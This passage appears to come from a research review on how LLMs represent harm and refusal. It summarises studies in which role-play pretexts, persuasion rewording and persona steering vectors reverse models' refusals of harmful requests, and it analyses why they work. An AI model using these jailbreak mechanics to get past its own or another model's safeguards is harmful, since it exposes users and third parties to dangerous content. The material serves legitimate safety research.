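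Refusal also varies more than a single direction can capture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of vague questions and of requests that presuppose a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Yet adding any one of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, as if they shared a single control. The directions differed mostly in how the model phrased its refusal. So if an intervention makes a role-playing model refuse again, that alone does not show that the model has recognised the harm.

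### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing the hidden state at the last token of the request with the state at the chat template's last formatting token before the answer. They did this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Both states can depend on the whole request, so either could hold anything the model has computed about it.

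The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the model's representations of accepted harmful requests mostly lay closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, they lay closer to those of other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests mostly lay closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. Zhao and colleagues concluded that models encode harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly at the end of the formatting.

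They then built a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but both made models refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction, so counting only refusals would not have distinguished the two.

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also a typical start to a refusal. For these requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answers to "Certainly", whereas steering towards refusal mostly kept them at "No". For harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness produced "No", but steering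 away from refusal did not.

This is a version of the label-reversal test. The harmfulness direction passes because it produces a refusal after a plain request and "Certainly" after a question about harm. The refusal direction behaves more like a push towards refusal words, regardless of their meaning in context.

Zhao and colleagues next measured harmfulness in successful jailbreak prompts. Their score compares a request's state with the average harmful and harmless states, and a positive score means the request falls on the harmful side. With prompt templates into which an attacker inserts a request, the score stayed positive for every successful prompt in both Llama models, as disconnection predicts, but for only 53.5% in Qwen2.

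Persuasion, which rewrites the request as an appeal, gave lower figures in the Llama models (41.6% in Llama 2 and 65.0% in Llama 3) but 75.0% in Qwen2. So a model can also stop representing a request as harmful, as discounting predicts. But persuasion rewords the request itself, so the score may fall because the new wording looks milder rather than because the model believes something different about the setting.

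*Who's asking?*, an earlier study by Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), offers more direct evidence that models can discount harm. The researchers used steering vectors for traits such as altruism and selfishness to change Llama 2 13B's impression of the user, leaving the model's own persona alone. The model was more willing to answer dangerous questions from a user it took to be altruistic. To see why, the researchers copied hidden states from the questions into a separate prompt instructing the model to describe them. For some user personas, the descriptions were more charitable than before. The model had apparently reinterpreted the question because of who was asking, not because of any fictional framing.

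### What changes when role-play reverses a refusal

The most detailed study of role-play itself is *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* by Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026). They took 920 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless version of each with the same topic, grammar and requested format. They put every request to four chat models, first plainly and then inside four role-play framings, each made up of a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain requests, depending on the model and collection. The refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4% when averaged over the four framings.

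The researchers then compared hidden states at the request and at the formatting tokens where the answer begins. In each place they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Let *r* be this contrast for plain requests, and *δ* the contrast for the same requests inside a framing. Their measure is

*ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)*

It equals 1 if the framing leaves the contrast unchanged, and 0 if the framed contrast has no component along the original direction. With invented numbers, suppose *r* is (3, 4). A framed contrast of (2.4, 3.2) gives 0.8, and one of (0.3, 0.4) gives 0.1. A contrast of (−4, 3) is as long as the original but perpendicular to it, so it gives 0.

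*Steering Fiction, Role-Play and Persona Directions* includes only requests that a model refused without the fictional or role-play framing, and splits them by whether the framing reversed the refusal. The table shows the range across Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B in the last quarter of their layers.

| Contrast relative to plain requests | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| At the request, refusal reversed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
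| At the request, refusal held | 0.74–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Where the answer begins, refusal reversed | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Where the answer begins, refusal held | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

The fourth model, Qwen3 14B, never refused a framed request, so it has no "refusal held" group. Its other readings follow the same pattern.

This looks like disconnection, because the contrast was about equally strong at the request whether or not the refusal survived. At the start of the answer, it was weak in both groups, and weaker when role-play had reversed the refusal. Most of this loss came from the contrast becoming shorter; its direction changed less, and less consistently. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers used one common reference for both and left out framings with few surviving refusals. They found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 70B, in Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning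 switched on, and with prompts written by an automated method.

A model processes text from left to right, so the closing instructions could not have affected the hidden states over the request or lowered the contrast there. If those instructions made the model discount the harm as unreal, that effect could appear only later, where the answer begins. The high reading at the request is therefore evidence against discounting only for the parts of the framing that come before it.

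The low reading at the start of the answer is also ambiguous, because Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this part of the text mostly encodes refusal. When a model is about to answer both the harmful request and its harmless counterpart, the two states there should be similar whatever the reason for answering. Chowdhury and colleagues also caution that a small difference between averages does not show how much information about harm a classifier could still recover.

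The comparison between plain and framed prompts also has a flaw, because only the plain prompts included a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. In Llama and Qwen, the missing message could account for some of the change. Gemma's template does not accept system messages, so neither condition included one. Its contrast on AdvBench was 0.80 at the request and 0.11 where the answer begins, compared with 0.26 when refusal held. In that model, at least, the pattern doesn't depend on the system message.

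### Bringing refusal back

To test whether the states at the start of the answer affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues added back the difference between the plain and framed contrasts. With the best settings, the models again refused every harmful request that role-play had stopped them from refusing. These tests were exploratory because the researchers built the directions from the same requests they tested.

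They separated the parts of the framing more carefully, testing all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions under a fixed policy on system messages. On average over three models, the persona alone raised harmful compliance by only 3.7 points, but it added 14.4 to 31.2 points when at least one other part was present. The scenario and closing instructions also had much larger effects in combination than alone. The small effect of the persona alone suggests that a persona is not enough to make a model comply, although the other parts may help the model adopt the role.

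The researchers then steered the states at the start of the answer towards their average without a given part, such as the scenario, and tested the effect on held-out requests. Without a persona, cancelling the scenario this way lowered harmful compliance by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma. It also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

If the scenario had switched on a mark meaning "this is not real" and steering had switched it off, the model should have gone back to its ordinary behaviour, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Without any framing, Llama refused 1.9% of the harmless AdvBench requests and Gemma 18.1%. The steered models refused harmless requests much more often, so the edit probably acted as a general push towards refusal, like the shared control that Joad and colleagues describe.

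Swapping the outputs of attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, was more selective. At the position where the answer begins in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the outputs of three heads with those recorded for the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on 258 held-back requests, and refusals of harmless requests changed by at most 0.4 points.

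That small change is weak evidence that the swap preserves good answers, because Llama was already answering harmless requests poorly inside this framing. Before the swap, only 14.3% of its answers to them were useful, and 57.4% showed some breakdown in quality. The reverse swap, which put the scenario's outputs into a prompt without it, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. The three heads influence refusal, but they do not act as an on/off switch for role-play.

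### Carrying out and analysing

Chowdhury and colleagues also asked what the three heads respond to. One guess was whether a prompt asks the model to carry out an activity or to analyse it. They wrote three pairs of framed prompts that differed only in this instruction. Llama refused every sampled request to carry out the activity, and complied harmfully with 53.1% to 81.2% of the requests to analyse it.

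Moving the heads' outputs from the "carry out" prompts into the "analyse" prompts reduced harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points. Moving the outputs of random heads changed it by at most 3.1 points. On this evidence alone, the heads would seem to represent the difference between doing something and discussing it, which partly resembles the difference between sincere and framed speech.

A further control undermined this reading. The researchers swapped the heads' outputs between prompts that all asked for analysis but were worded differently. If the heads encoded only the type of instruction, these swaps should have had no effect, but one lowered harmful compliance by 12.5 points and another raised it by 25.0. The heads respond to wording at least as clearly as to the type of instruction, so the experiment did not isolate a stable distinction between carrying out a request and analysing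 it.

Without that control, the paper could have reported a small set of components that mark a request as hypothetical. Testing a fiction direction with only one way of introducing a story carries the same risk.

### Pretexts and stories

The four framings were professional and analytic pretexts, not stories. The model played someone with a scholarly, military or security-related reason to discuss the request. A reply to an analyst is supposed to be accurate, and the analyst could complain if it were not. By Searle's test, most of what the model wrote would therefore count as assertion, even though it wrote in a role, and a mark for non-literal speech would have applied to little of it.

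The pretexts may work much as an altruistic user does, by giving the model a good reason for the request. The closing instructions also mentioned simulation throughout the "carry out" and "analyse" test, so fiction and pretext were never separated. The study is therefore good evidence that role-play prompts change states that affect refusal, but it provides very little evidence about whether models treat a request as unreal.

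An actual story might work differently, because a model writing a thriller has more reason to treat the text as unreal than one assisting an analyst, and could therefore discount the harm. Lampinen and colleagues' truth readings hardly changed after an openly told story, except when the story was about the model itself. If harm readings are as stable, stories would have to weaken refusal by disconnection or through a persona. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing stories with pretexts.

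Zhao and colleagues' question about harm could help tell these explanations apart. After a framed request, the experimenter could ask the model, outside the story, whether the request could cause real-world harm. A model that discounts the harm should answer no, while one that has only lost the link to refusal should answer yes and comply anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues in which role-playing models sometimes acknowledged the risks in their written reasoning and then gave the harmful answer. If the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer, this favours disconnection or a compliant persona in those cases.

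### Personas that block refusal

Steering and capping towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers in Lu and colleagues' study, as the persona explanation predicts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for the stage at which a persona interferes with refusal. They built a direction for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on 313 forbidden requests. Steering towards it cut Llama's refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

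Adding the refusal direction early in the network did not restore Llama's refusals, but adding it late brought them back to between 42.8% and 65.5%. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes that it should refuse, and that the persona keeps this from affecting the answer. The persona direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction (cosine similarity −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen), so it is not simply the reverse of it. It was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis (0.10 and 0.13), so a model can become compliant without moving far from the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis.

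Removing the persona direction two layers after adding it restored Llama's refusals to 85.9%, against 1.6% for a random direction, and brought Qwen's slightly above their original level. Removing it four layers after adding it restored Llama's refusals to 49.8%. The paper's strongest result, 96.8% for Llama, came from removing the direction at the same layer where it was added, which is a weaker test because it largely undoes the edit.

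More than half of Llama's steered answers (56.2%) were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and only 42.2% counted as bypassing refusal. The persona was also defined by compliance itself, with no character or story, so the study shows that such a state can block refusal, but not that role-play prompts produce it.

### Personas set by prompt and by steering

All these tests assume that a persona installed by steering resembles one that a user requests. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for safety in *Persona Non Grata*. They defined 25 personas by personality traits, such as high conscientiousness or low agreeableness, and gave them to models either in a system prompt or by steering. The models received about 380 harmful requests on eight subjects, and another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

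| Unsafe answers, average over personas | Persona set by prompt | Persona set by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Steering was much more dangerous than prompting in Llama, but much less dangerous in the other three models. When Li and colleagues set personas by prompt, the same ones tended to be dangerous in every model, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. These rankings did not predict which personas were dangerous under steering.

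The most surprising case is a persona with high conscientiousness and high agreeableness. In Llama, it was among the safest personas under prompting, as its description would suggest, but under steering it gave more unsafe answers than any other, including one that combined manipulative and callous traits. The difference remained when the researchers matched how strongly the persona showed in answers to harmless questions, with 3.8% unsafe answers under prompting and 81.8% under steering. The unsafe answers were coherent, so damage to the model's fluency does not explain them. The same reversal appeared in one of two larger models trained to reason step by step.

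Li and colleagues offer a partial geometric explanation. In Llama, the conscientiousness direction points away from the refusal direction more than any other trait direction they tested. Adding it therefore pushes the model away from refusal, regardless of what the word "conscientious" means. A system prompt instead conveys the word's meaning and apparently leaves the refusal signal in place. The explanation fits combinations of traits and the other models less well.

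Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already found a similar difference for user personas. Steering Llama 2 13B's representation of the user changed its answers to dangerous questions but had little effect on its answers to harmless ones. Stating the same traits in the prompt tended to make it refuse more questions of both kinds.

These results don't fit easily with Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which a prompt and a steering vector both change the odds of the same hidden concept. If they did nothing else, the personas that are safe under prompting should also be safe under steering. A steering vector evidently has other components as well, and one of them can make the model less likely to refuse.

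A fiction direction could have the same fault. If adding it to a plain chat makes the model answer requests it used to refuse, the model may be treating the exchange as a story, or the direction may overlap with the refusal direction. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by removing the overlapping component and steering again. If the replies still read as fiction but the refusals return, the direction affected refusal mainly through the overlap rather than the fictional frame.
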